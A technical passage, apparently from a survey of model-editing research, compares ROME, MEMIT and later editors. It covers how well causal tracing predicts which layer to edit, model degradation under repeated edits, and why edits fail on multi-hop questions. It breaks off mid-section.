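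Within one model, a single layer works for nearly every fact. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) compared the best fixed layer with the best layer for each fact. On CounterFact, the fixed layer reached a rewrite accuracy of 98.7% in GPT-2 XL, 99.95% in LLaMA2-7B and 100% in Gemma3-12B, while choosing a layer for each fact gave 100% in all three. The difference was larger on WikiBio, where choosing a layer for each fact raised accuracy from 82.6% to 89.0% in GPT-2 XL and from 85.4% to 93.0% in Gemma3-12B. These figures cover only the edited prompt, and many layers score near 100% on CounterFact, so we can't tell from them whether different facts would generalise best from different layers.

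### Spreading an update over several layers

ROME writes one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which writes thousands of facts at once and divides the change among several layers. For GPT-J, they chose layers 3 to 8 because causal tracing with frozen MLP outputs had shown that hidden states up to about layer 8 depend on further MLP processing to affect the model's output.

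MEMIT works in three stages:

1. For each fact, use gradient descent to find a change to the hidden state after layer 8, at the last subject token, that makes the model give the new answer.
2. Rewrite W_out in layer 3 so that it supplies a sixth of the required change for every fact.
3. Run the model again, measure how much of the change is still missing, and have layer 4 supply a fifth of it. Continue upward until layer 8, which supplies all that remains.

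The model has to run again after each step because what layer 3 now adds changes the output of layers 4 to 8. If those layers partly cancel the addition, the next update can compensate. This correction stops at layer 8, so for later layers MEMIT relies on the first-stage search, which already accounted for their effect.

At each layer, the update to W_out is

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where K₁ contains the new keys, R contains the values still missing from the layer's output, and C₀ is C multiplied by a constant that determines how strongly to protect old associations. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes the relation to ROME. Both methods balance preserving old outputs against storing new ones, but ROME requires the new value to be exact, while MEMIT accepts a least-squares compromise.

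In the Pike Place Market example, if C₀ is the identity matrix and only one layer is edited, MEMIT moves the Space Needle's output halfway to its target, from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.4, 0.8), which is enough for "Paris" to score highest. The market's output becomes (0.68, 0.16), a smaller change than under ROME with the same C, where it becomes (0.36, 0.32).

With a few edits, ROME carried over slightly better to paraphrases and spilled over slightly more. With many, the difference was dramatic. ROME did well for up to 10 consecutive edits in GPT-J but began to deteriorate at 32. After 10,000 CounterFact edits, the scores were:

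| Method (GPT-J) | Rewrite | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

ROME's scores match those of a random choice between the old and new objects. Fine-tuning kept a high rewrite score, but the model's text collapsed into repetition. MEMIT also worked in the larger, 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, where it scored 97.2, 82.2 and 70.8. Comparing MEMIT with ROME doesn't isolate the benefit of using several layers, because MEMIT also stores all the facts in one joint calculation, while ROME stores them one at a time.

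### Edits in one direction

Both methods store a link from subject to object and not the reverse. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model may still complete "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" with the Space Needle. The model produces the edited key when it processes the tower's name, and the reversed prompt doesn't contain that name because it is the answer. Changing both statements takes two edits. CounterFact doesn't test for this problem, because its paraphrases keep the subject and the direction of the question. They also don't require the model to use the edited fact as a step toward another answer.

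### Spill-over to unrelated facts

Neighbourhood prompts cover only subjects that share the old object. But under the update formula, a fact on any topic can change if its key overlaps with the edited fact's key. In *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on facts from many domains. They compared the hidden states of two facts at the last subject token, after the last layer that editing methods usually target. They then edited one fact and measured how much the model's output on the other changed.

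Across three models and five editing methods, including ROME and MEMIT, the similarity of the hidden states had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.92 with the overall change in the output scores, and 0.70 to 0.85 with the change in the original answer's log-probability. A measure based on gradient similarity did worse throughout. The correlations may be high partly because Baser and colleagues picked the 1,000 pairs per model to cover a wide range of changes. A large change also doesn't always mean that the answer became wrong. Still, engineers can use hidden-state similarity to estimate before an edit which other facts are most at risk, without computing any gradients.

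### Damage from repeated edits

Small disturbances add up when someone keeps editing the same model. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested GPT-J over a long series of single edits. With ROME, nearly every new edit succeeded until the model collapsed, but its recall of neighbouring facts worsened steadily long before that. This recall also declined with MEMIT, though the model forgot just over a third as many earlier edits as it did with ROME.

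Some of ROME's collapses happened because it did not use the averaged key everywhere in its update formula. The formula divides by (C⁻¹k)ᵀk, which is always positive when both keys are the same but can be close to zero when they differ, making the update enormous. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) introduced a corrected version, r-ROME, which uses the averaged key throughout.

Methods without this problem still damage the model, but more slowly. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 edits in batches of 100 and tracked the norms of the weight matrices, which measure the overall size of their entries. In Llama-3-8B, MEMIT changed layers 4 to 8, and the norms of the edited matrices grew to more than ten times their original values. With AlphaEdit, a variant of MEMIT designed to avoid directions that existing keys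 use, the norms doubled. The norms of the other layers stayed the same.

Larger matrices tend to produce larger outputs, which are all added to the same residual stream. Before the edits, layer 8's MLP contributed about 1% of the combined length of all the vectors that attention and MLP layers add to the stream. Afterward it contributed 7% with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT. With MEMIT, the five edited layers together contributed 85%. Gupta and colleagues call this "importance hacking", meaning that the edits succeed partly because the edited layers' outputs overwhelm those of the rest of the model. Later layers rescale the stream before they use it, so the information they receive from the other layers is much weaker.

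They also found that editors push the new facts too hard. The unedited Llama-3-8B gave correct answers an average probability of 49%, while edited facts reached 77% with MEMIT and 99% with EMMET, a version of ROME for batches. Their remedy, ENCORE, stops the search for a value as soon as the new answer is the most probable one in all the contexts used, and penalises the distance between the new and original weights. After 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, the scores were:

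| Method | Rewrite | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 |
| MEMIT with early stopping | 65.8 | 57.6 | 50.3 |
| MEMIT with the weight penalty | 85.7 | 77.1 | 58.5 |
| ENCORE (both) | 88.8 | 78.2 | 60.1 |

The penalty accounts for most of the improvement, and ENCORE also largely preserved the model's performance on six general language tasks. This supports the idea that norm growth causes the damage but doesn't prove it. The penalty limits every change to the weights, not only changes that make the matrix larger, so it may help just by keeping the edits small. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) also found growing norms in the edited matrices of GPT-2 XL under four editing methods, but the norm of the activations fell after editing, which further complicates the explanation. Even with ENCORE, the neighbourhood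 score of 60.1 is far below the 85.7 that Yoon and colleagues measured after single edits to the same model.

More recent editors remain stable over more edits. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) introduces REVIVE, which protects the dominant directions of the weight matrix. It substantially restrained the growth that MEMIT caused in layer 3 of GPT-J over 10,000 edits. In *More Edits, More Stable* (2026), Ma, Chen and colleagues found that the editors that best survive long series of edits all normalise the gradients used to compute each new value, using running statistics from earlier edits. When they removed this step, performance collapsed immediately. With it, early edits could make later ones more likely to succeed. They proved that normalisation, combined with a penalty on large weight changes, keeps the updates bounded in size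 and makes them increasingly perpendicular to one another, so new edits interfere less with old ones.

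## Whether locating a fact tells you where to edit it

Before using ROME or MEMIT, researchers have to choose which layers to edit. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to guide the choice, and others still do. Kwon and colleagues, for example, edit the six consecutive layers whose tracing effects have the largest sum. Choosing layers this way assumes that a fact is easiest to change in the layers that store it. Researchers also take a successful edit as confirmation that they found the layers that store the fact.

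The second inference holds only if edits at other layers fail, but Hase and colleagues successfully edited GPT-J at eight of the nine layers they tried. They also tested the first inference by comparing tracing results with editing results for each fact.

### Averages and single facts

Meng and colleagues had compared averages. In GPT-2 XL, the average tracing effect and the average edit quality both peak in the middle layers. But two averages can agree even if tracing is no guide to where to edit an individual fact. Suppose ten facts are all easiest to edit at layer 6, but tracing assigns eight of them to layer 6 and two to layer 18. Both averages peak at layer 6, yet following the trace for those two facts would mean editing the wrong layer.

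Hase and colleagues used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already completed correctly. For each fact and layer, they added noise to the subject, restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers, and measured what fraction of the correct answer's lost probability this recovered. For many facts, restoring the outputs had the strongest effect outside layers 4–9, the range where ROME and MEMIT edits are known to work. The effect peaked at layers 1–3 for some facts and at layers 16–20 for others.

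They then edited every fact with ROME at each of the nine layers. If tracing identified the best place to edit, the facts with strong tracing effects at layer 6 should have been the easiest to change there. But the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score at layer 6 was −0.13, so those facts tended to be slightly harder to change. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

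A regression across all nine layers leads to the same conclusion. The choice of layer alone explains 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores. Adding the tracing effect, with a separate slope for each layer, raises this to 94.8%.

The 94.7% needs careful interpretation because nearly all of the variance must come from the gap between layer 28, where ROME's edits fail, and the other layers, where they almost always succeed. At layer 6 the average score is 99%, so there are hardly any differences between facts for tracing to predict.

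Paraphrase scores are a fairer test because they vary much more. The choice of layer alone explains 27.9% of the variance in these scores, and adding tracing results raises that to 30.3%. The 2.4-point gain is statistically significant but would be little help to someone choosing a layer.

Tracing might also fail because most facts are spread so widely that any edit changes part of them. To check this, Hase and colleagues selected 74 facts with concentrated effects, meaning that at most three layers besides the peak had an effect at least half as large as the peak's. Tracing added only 0.2 points for these facts. The main result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset of questions, with a wider tracing window, and when they looked only at the last subject token. Replacing tracing with a test that sets MLP outputs to zero made no difference.

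### Making the edit more like the trace

Causal tracing starts from a damaged name and tests which states restore the true answer, while an ordinary edit starts from an intact name and installs a false answer. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four variants of the editing problem, some of them closer to tracing. In their example, the prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the true answer is "Spain", and the ordinary edit makes the model answer "Sweden".

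They tried each variant with ROME, with MEMIT over five layers, and with constrained fine-tuning of one or five layers. The ranges below cover all four methods and refer to the rewrite score:

| Editing problem | Goal | Variance explained by layer alone | Points added by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary edit | Answer "Sweden" | 67.7–94.7% | 0.1–0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer that the model gives when noise hides the name | 6.7–75.1% | 0.0–1.5 |
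| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 64.3–92.5% | 0.0–0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 38.3–90.5% | 0.0–1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Answer "Spain" even when noise hides the name | 34.5–69.7% | 0.3–3.2 |

Erasure and amplification are the most informative cases because both act on a fact the model already has. If tracing shows where that fact is, it should help with these edits, but it hardly does. The tracing reversal results also show that high scores can't fully explain why tracing helps so little. When a single layer was fine-tuned, the choice of layer explained only 6.7% of the variance, and adding tracing did not improve the prediction even though most of the variance was still unexplained.

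Tracing helped most in fact forcing with fine-tuning, where it added 2.7 points for one layer and 3.2 for five. Hase and colleagues attribute this to the noise in the input. Tracing was less useful in amplification, which also raises the probability of the same target answer but leaves the name intact. Even in fact forcing, they found it better to ignore the trace and always edit an early or middle layer.

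MEMIT and five-layer fine-tuning can change exactly the five layers restored during tracing, but their results agreed with the tracing results no better than those of single-layer edits did.

### When rewording moves the trace

A fact's place in the weights can't depend on how someone phrases the question, but the traced layer does. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, present a graphical tool for tracing and editing facts, and try it on a few prompts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers:

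| Prompt | Traced layer |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | 14 |

An engineer who traced one of these prompts to choose a layer for ROME would get a different answer from one who traced another.

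Five prompts about two landmarks can't show how common this is, and the shifts may look larger than they are. If several neighbouring layers have nearly equal effects, a small change is enough to move the peak. The peak can also move with the window size, which is the number of layers restored at once. Hase and colleagues note that with a ten-layer window, the value for layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1–5, while that for layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1–10. This favours layer 5, and with smaller windows many of the peaks move toward the ends of the model.

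It's also possible that the model relies on different layers for different wordings. Wang and colleagues give roughly this explanation for why formulas and worked instances trace to different depths, and they used the traces to choose separate groups of layers to edit. If the model does work this way, a trace shows how it handles one prompt, and an edit based on that trace may work better for that prompt than for others.

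Unstable traces may also have contributed to the near-zero correlations. Random error in a measurement weakens its correlation with other variables, so tracing only one prompt per fact could hide a real link between storage and editing. Averaging traces over several wordings of each fact would be a stronger test.

### One good layer for the whole model

Choosing a layer for each fact may be unnecessary, since one fixed layer per model works for nearly every fact. Datta and colleagues found that the layers that worked well for editing were largely the same across five datasets but differed between models. So even if tracing can't show which layer to edit for each fact, it could still help find a good layer for the model.

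Tracing has had mixed results as a way to choose which layer to edit. On WikiBio, editing the traced layer gave a rewrite accuracy of 68.9% in GPT-2 XL and 68.2% in Gemma3-12B, about 14 and 17 points lower than editing the best fixed layer. Tracing did better than choosing a layer at random.

Datta and colleagues propose a faster method based on gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would affect the model's loss on a given answer. For each layer, they take the dot product of the gradient for the old answer and the gradient for the new one. They add up the results over a sample of facts and edit the layer with the highest total. In GPT-2 XL, the layers chosen this way had overall scores about 2% higher on average than the layers chosen by tracing, and they scored higher in nearly every combination of dataset and editing method. The method ran 30 to 60 times faster than trying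 every layer. Unlike tracing, it uses the new answer as well as the old one, so it measures something closer to the edit itself.

*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a modest gain from tracing in Gemma3, a model that processes images as well as text. Editing the traced layers instead of the last three raised one of two generalisation scores from 70.9 to 75.0. It also lowered one of two scores for leaving other knowledge unchanged, from 19.8 to 17.4, and the remaining measures changed by less than half a point. The last three layers are a weak baseline, since the model does little further processing after an edit there.

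*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports correlations of 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream, which also describe whole models, not individual facts. Park and Jo moved a four-layer editing window through each model and compared average edit success with the average tracing effect at the same depth. They traced and edited different facts, so they couldn't compare the two results fact by fact. The high correlation in LLaDA is therefore compatible with the near-zero correlations in GPT-J.

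In Dream, edits kept working in layers that contributed little to recall, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that edits work best where recall happens. A faulty trace probably doesn't explain this, because two other localisation methods agreed with the trace. Park and Jo ended up choosing which layers to edit in each model by trying them all.

### Edits at random attention heads

A successful edit is weak evidence about location if an edit somewhere else would have worked too. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) compares edits at different locations for a behaviour, answering truthfully, rather than a fact. It uses Alpaca-7B, which has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each.

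The study began by repeating an earlier experiment. The researchers trained a probe on each of the 1,024 heads to distinguish true answers from false ones and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. While the model wrote its answers, they added to each selected head's output a vector pointing from the average activation for false answers toward the average for true ones. The answers became more truthful and stayed informative. The same procedure at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect, and the selected heads clearly outperformed 16 random sets of 16 heads.

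This is weaker evidence that the selected heads control truthfulness than it seems, because the probe and the added vector come from the same activations. If a head's activations barely separate true answers from false ones, the vector computed from them will be mostly noise, so adding it may fail even if a better edit to that head would work.

To remove this advantage, the researchers searched for the best edit at each set of heads. They used LoRA, which freezes the model and learns small added matrices. They trained these matrices to favour true answers over false ones, and restricted the changes to the heads in that set. Training at the 16 selected heads worked about as well as training without that restriction, and training at 16 random heads often worked just as well.

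Sixteen heads might give training enough flexibility to produce almost any behaviour, so the researchers also tested 24 random heads one at a time. Five matched the unrestricted training, and none of these had an accurate probe. The originally selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities the model assigns to given answers rather than what it writes.

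Truthfulness is a broad tendency, and a model may have many more ways to produce it than to produce a single fact about the Space Needle. But the lesson that a good search can succeed in a poor location still applies to ROME, because ROME also searches for a value that works at a layer someone has chosen.

### How a layer can change a fact it never stored

Makelov and colleagues propose a mechanism for this, based on the dormant routes they found when patching single directions. After a ROME edit, the edited layer only has to detect the subject and add a vector that leads later layers to the new answer. It can do both without having stored the old answer.

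To show the connection, they approximated each ROME edit in GPT-2 XL by leaving the weights alone and changing the layer's activations x along one direction v, so that x becomes x − (vᵀx)v. The direction has the form

v = αW⁺a + u

where W is the layer's output matrix, W⁺ is its pseudoinverse, a is the vector that ROME adds to the layer's output, and α is a scale factor. The first part produces the output that the edit needs. The second part, u, lies in the null space of W, which means that W turns it into zero. The original layer therefore ignores u completely, but u helps v respond to the right subject.

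In layers 20–35, this intervention closely matched ROME. It depended on u, a part of the activations that has no effect on the unedited layer's output. When Makelov and colleagues removed u, every rewrite score in the comparison fell below 0.001, on a scale where 1 is complete success.

Directions like this should exist in almost any MLP layer between the name and the answer, because the layer's activations usually differ between subjects and W can produce a vector that later layers respond to. In the task with John and Mary, Makelov and colleagues found an effective patching direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

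They don't consider edits that work this way failures, since an edit is supposed to change the model. It is a mistake, though, to conclude from ROME's success that the fact was in that layer. They measured only the rewrite score and the overall disturbance, so the result doesn't show that such an edit would carry over to related facts.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these directions illusions. They show that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the definition, and they attribute the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. Their objection matters for anyone using patches to explain a model, but it applies less to the comparison with ROME, where the direction comes from the edit itself rather than from a trained patch.

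### Three explanations for the mismatch

Hase and colleagues summarise their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Training may have put the Space Needle's location in layer 5, but layer 15 could have held it just as well, so an edit can put a new location in layer 15. The hypothesis predicts that edits will work at many depths and that the best layer will depend more on the model than on the fact, and both predictions hold. Hase and colleagues still find the idea surprising, because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, and rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages it.

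An example from Benz and colleagues suggests that an edited fact behaves differently from one learned in training, which would be unexpected if one layer were as good a place to store a fact as another. Given "Elon Musk was born in", GPT-2 XL continues with "South Africa". With the logit lens, the first sign of this answer appears at layer 39, where "Cape" ranks eighth, and "South" reaches first place at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changes the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" already ranks first at layer 24.

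Hase and colleagues also raise a second explanation, that the edit overrides what other layers add. On this account, the old association stays in the weights, but the edited layer contributes enough to outweigh it. That would explain why "Germany" appears so early. Benz and colleagues saw similar results when they edited layer 7, the layer that tracing identified for this fact, so "Germany" doesn't appear early just because the edit was in the wrong place. Gupta and colleagues found that editing methods give new facts much higher probabilities than the model gives its own correct answers, which also fits this explanation. The dormant routes show how editing a layer that doesn't hold the fact could still override it.

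An edit can override a fact from a layer before or after the ones that store it. In a later layer, the edit can outweigh what the storing layers have already added. If the edit is in an earlier layer, its effect has to persist after the storing layers make their additions, which ROME's search already takes into account.

Hochman and colleagues offer the third explanation, that an edit succeeds because it changes a necessary step in processing the name, whichever layer holds the fact. If so, edits should work better at layers on the fact's path than at layers the path skips, and they should stop working once the attribute is complete.

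The second prediction fits the evidence poorly. In the Llama and Qwen models that Hochman and colleagues studied, the attribute is complete within the first quarter of the layers on average, and even the spare routes end about halfway through the layers. They didn't measure GPT-J, but ROME still works in that model at layer 25 of 28, which is very late for a necessary step.

The first prediction needs a direct test, since their experiments patch hidden states without changing the weights. A test could edit the same fact at a layer on its path and, separately, at a nearby layer the path skips. If edits work by overriding, both should succeed on the original prompt. If edits have to change a necessary step, the one at the skipped layer should do clearly worse.

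For now, overriding is the best explanation for why edits at so many depths succeed on their own prompts. It doesn't explain why edits at some layers carry over to paraphrases better than edits at others. The necessary-step account may help explain that difference, because an edit made at a layer before the model has finished processing the name can pass through more of the steps that a learned fact goes through.

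### What tracing got right

Hase and colleagues still see some value in tracing. In their view, it shows where hidden states carry information about a fact, which is a different question from where to change the weights. They also credit it with drawing attention to the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

Tests on three further masked diffusion models support the choice of token. Park and Jo edited 100 facts in each model, using its best four layers, and measured how often the new answer appeared:

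| Model | First subject token | Last subject token | First token after the subject | Final input position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-1.5 | 68% | 95% | 41% | 52% |
| DiffuLLaMA | 65% | 96% | 33% | 0% |
| DiffuGPT-m | 62% | 91% | 65% | 25% |

In the first two models, tracing points to the last token of the subject's name, but in DiffuGPT-m it peaks at the first token, where edits succeed much less often. Tracing therefore narrows the search to the name but doesn't always find the best token to edit.

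In an ordinary language model, the last subject token is an obvious choice even without tracing, because it is the first position with access to the whole name. Hase and colleagues add that nobody had yet tested the choice of token fact by fact, as they had done for layers, so the evidence for it is still based on averages. Tracing also didn't show which part of the layer to edit, since both MLP layers and attention can have large effects. Editing experiments later showed that changing the MLP weights works better.

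## Facts that are looked up again in deeper layers

An edit can succeed on its own prompt and on paraphrases but fail when the fact is only a step toward another answer. Suppose an engineer edits GPT-J to give Hartford instead of Madrid as the capital of Spain. The edited model answers "Hartford" when asked for the capital of Spain, but it still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of Pablo Picasso's country of citizenship.

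The Picasso question is multi-hop, meaning that it needs two or more facts in sequence. The model has to work out that Picasso is a citizen of Spain and then recall Spain's capital. Spain is the implicit subject because the question never names it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) give this example in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* and argue that the model looks up Spain's capital in deeper layers than the edit reached.

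### The same edit as a first or second step

Suppose a model is edited to say that the capital of Spain is Hartford. Completing "The mayor of the capital city of Spain is" requires the edited fact first and then the name of Hartford's mayor. Completing "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is" requires identifying Spain first and then using the edited fact. Zhang and colleagues took about 300 two-hop questions of each kind from MQuAKE, a benchmark of multi-hop questions for edited models. They edited layers 3–8 of GPT-J's 28 layers using PMET, a refinement of MEMIT.

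The edited model gave the new answer to 64.3% of the questions that used the edited fact first, but to only 2.9% of those that used it second. Before the edits, GPT-J correctly answered 50.6% of the first group and 41.7% of the second, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap.

The mayor question contains the word "Spain", so the edited layers receive the key they were edited for. In the Barcelona question, the model has to derive Spain from Barcelona, and it may not do so until after layers 3–8.

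### Spain before Madrid at the final position

To see when this happens, Zhang and colleagues applied the logit lens at the final position of two-hop prompts. The implicit subject was most readable at layers 15–17 and the answer at layers 21–24. They rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1, so the peaks show where a word is most readable but not how readable it is there. In direct questions, the subject had no comparable peak before the answer's curve began to rise.

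They then tested whether the model uses the implicit subject. They changed the hidden state at one layer at a time so that the words for the implicit subject got the lowest score in the vocabulary, while keeping the answer's probability at that layer roughly the same. Doing this at layers 17–19 made the right answer less likely in the model's final output. Suppressing an unrelated word had no noticeable effect, and neither did suppressing the subject in the middle layers on direct questions.

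A similar test on MLP outputs showed effects at layers 17–21, where Zhang and colleagues think the second lookup happens. This evidence is weaker because they measured the answer's probability in the same MLP output they had altered. If the directions for "Spain" and "Madrid" overlap, removing one from a vector also weakens the other, even if the layer never used "Spain" to find "Madrid". The hidden-state test is better evidence that GPT-J uses the implicit subject, but it doesn't show which later components use it.

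*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) reports a similar division in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. The paper estimated how important each component was on 100 two-hop questions. MLPs were important in layers 0–10 and again around layers 17–22, and both attention and MLPs were important in layers 29–35.

### Adding a deep edit

IFMET, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, edits each fact twice:

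1. Edit layers 3–8 with the direct prompt "The capital city of Spain is", using the last subject token.
2. Find facts that lead to Spain, such as Barcelona's country, and use them to write two-hop prompts.
3. Edit layers 16–20 so that "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is" also produces "Hartford", this time using the final position.

They tested it on 3,000 MQuAKE questions that chain two to four facts, with one to four of the facts edited. The table separates questions with edits at or nearer the start of the chain from those with edits at or nearer the end, and leaves out 390 questions with edits only in the middle. In the last two rows, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

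| Method | New answer, edit near start | New answer, edit near end | Old answer, edit near start | Old answer, edit near end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited GPT-J | 6.0% | 7.0% | 38.4% | 44.3% |
| PMET | 12.1% | 6.5% | 23.6% | 41.9% |
| IFMET | 20.2% | 33.4% | 20.2% | 24.3% |
| PMET, written reasoning | 19.8% | 11.9% | 23.1% | 43.2% |
| IFMET, written reasoning | 31.7% | 35.2% | 17.7% | 26.3% |

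As the theory predicts, the deep edit helps most when the edited fact is near the end of the chain, where it raises the share of new answers from 6.5% to 33.4%. The model still gives the old answer to about a quarter of these questions.

IFMET differs from PMET in its layers, its prompts and the position it edits, so Zhang and colleagues removed these changes one at a time on a smaller set of questions:

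| Version | Multi-hop accuracy | Neighbourhood score |
|---|---|---|
| PMET | 15.9 | 78.6 |
| Full IFMET | 28.4 | 69.9 |
| Deep edit only | 23.1 | 62.6 |
| Second edit uses the direct prompt | 17.7 | 77.7 |
| Second edit is in shallow layers | 15.1 | 70.3 |
| Second edit is not at the final position | 18.1 | 78.6 |

The improvement depends on both the two-hop prompts and the deeper layers. Two-hop prompts gave no benefit in the shallow layers, and a deep edit with the direct prompt barely helped. This is likely because the direct and two-hop prompts produce different keys. At the final position of the Barcelona question, the hidden state combines information about Spain with the request for a capital, and it need not resemble the state at the word "Spain".

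In LLaMA-2-7B, which has 32 layers, IFMET raised multi-hop accuracy from 16.4 to 28.4. Accuracy still reached 26.9 when the model itself supplied the facts for the two-hop prompts.

These results don't prove that layers 16–20 originally stored Spain's capital, since the deep edit may simply override it. IFMET's training prompts also resemble the test questions and use the same kinds of relations, so the model may partly learn to answer "Hartford" after certain phrasings, which would fit the fall in the neighbourhood score.

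### When the first answer arrives too late

In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran, Gottesman and colleagues found two successive lookups without editing any weights. In their example, "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", John Lennon is the implicit subject and Yoko Ono is the answer. They inserted hidden states from this prompt into a second prompt that makes the model describe what each state represents.

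On questions that LLaMA 3 8B answered correctly, the implicit subject first became readable at layer 8.9 of 32 on average, at the end of the first description (here, the word "Imagine"). The answer first became readable at layer 13.5 on average, at the final position. These averages cover only the cases in which the method recovered the right name, which were 46% for the subject and 74% for the answer. The order was the same in all six models tested, which had 6.9 to 70 billion parameters.

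If a model identifies Lennon too late, the remaining layers may not hold the fact about his spouse. To test this, Biran and colleagues collected questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer both steps separately. In LLaMA 3 8B, the implicit subject became readable three layers later on these questions than on questions the model answered correctly. The delay was smaller in three other models. In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the implicit subject became readable slightly earlier on the failed questions.

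Back-patching saves a hidden state from a later layer and inserts it into an earlier layer at the same position during a second run, so the model can process that state with layers it had already passed. In experiments on questions that the model had first answered incorrectly, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer for 32–66% of them, depending on the model and position.

This result is an upper limit on what back-patching could achieve, because Biran and colleagues chose the layers after seeing which ones worked. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs of layers, so some successes may be due to chance. Back-patching gives the model both extra processing and another chance to use facts stored in early layers. It therefore supports the idea that the model runs out of suitable layers, but doesn't show that what the model lacks is always access to a stored fact.

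### A second copy in the upper layers

Small models trained on invented facts allow a cleaner test because the researcher controls which facts appear in combination. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained eight-layer transformers on random facts about 2,000 entities. The training data included every fact on its own, along with some two-step combinations drawn from 95% of the facts. The other 5% never appeared in a combination.

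The models fitted the training data after about 14,000 steps but answered at most 9.2% of new combinations of the first group. After roughly 50 times as much training, they answered nearly all of these combinations. This delay between memorising examples and generalising is called grokking. The models did not learn to combine the other 5%, even after 2 million steps.

The logit lens and activation patching suggested that the layers up to layer 5 found the implicit subject and the later layers looked up the second fact. To answer combined questions, the later layers therefore needed their own copy of any fact that could serve as the second step, but training did not reward copying facts that appeared only on their own. On the failed questions, layer 5 still held the right implicit subject and second relation, so the error came from the second lookup.

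Wang and colleagues then made the first four layers share their weights with the last four, so that a fact stored in one half was available in both. The models slowly learned to combine the facts they had previously failed on.

The models didn't need a second copy of the facts in deeper layers to compare two entities, for example by age. They looked up both ages in parallel in the lower layers and compared them in the upper layers, and they succeeded even with facts that had never appeared in a comparison. The need for a second copy therefore comes from having to finish one lookup before starting the next, not from using two facts.

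If large models learn the same way, they would have copies in deeper layers mainly of facts that often came up indirectly in their training text. Editing the copy in earlier layers would leave the deeper one unchanged.

### Which layers need a newly trained fact

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, tested this idea on OLMo-7b, a pretrained model with 32 layers. They fine-tuned it on new facts about invented people and tested consequences that it had never seen:

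- The new fact comes first. After learning that John Doe lives in Tokyo, the model should infer that people in his city speak Japanese.
- The new fact comes second. After learning that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo, the model should name him as mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple.

They repeated the training with some layers frozen. The table gives the average rank of the right answer among the possible ones, where 0 is best:

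| Layers frozen during training | New fact comes first | New fact comes second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no training) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model could use a new fact as the first step of an inference only if training changed its early and middle layers, and as the second step only if training changed its late layers. Every trained version recalled the new facts perfectly, so asking about them directly could not have revealed this difference. Freezing the first 24 layers even improved the model's use of new facts as a second step, perhaps because training then had to store more of each fact in the late layers.

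These results are sensitive to the learning rate, and Feng and colleagues concentrated on rates at which the inferences worked most reliably. They also found that late attention heads stored some of the new information, so the late copy isn't only in the MLP layers.

In another experiment, Feng and colleagues studied how models learn to use stored facts. They made up a rule under which "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained models on examples of such facts and their implications, then taught them new "dax" facts. Models that had seen all the implications before the facts were much worse at inferring the new "wug" statements than models that had seen the facts first or the two mixed together. Training on an implication can reward a model for retrieving the underlying fact only if that fact is already in the weights. Otherwise, the model can only memorise the implication.

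### Copying a ROME edit to several depths

Feng and colleagues conclude that facts should be edited throughout the model. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, tried something similar with ROME in GPT-J. They first edited one layer at a time, then computed separate edits for six layers and installed them all together. Here "direct" means a reworded question about the edited fact:

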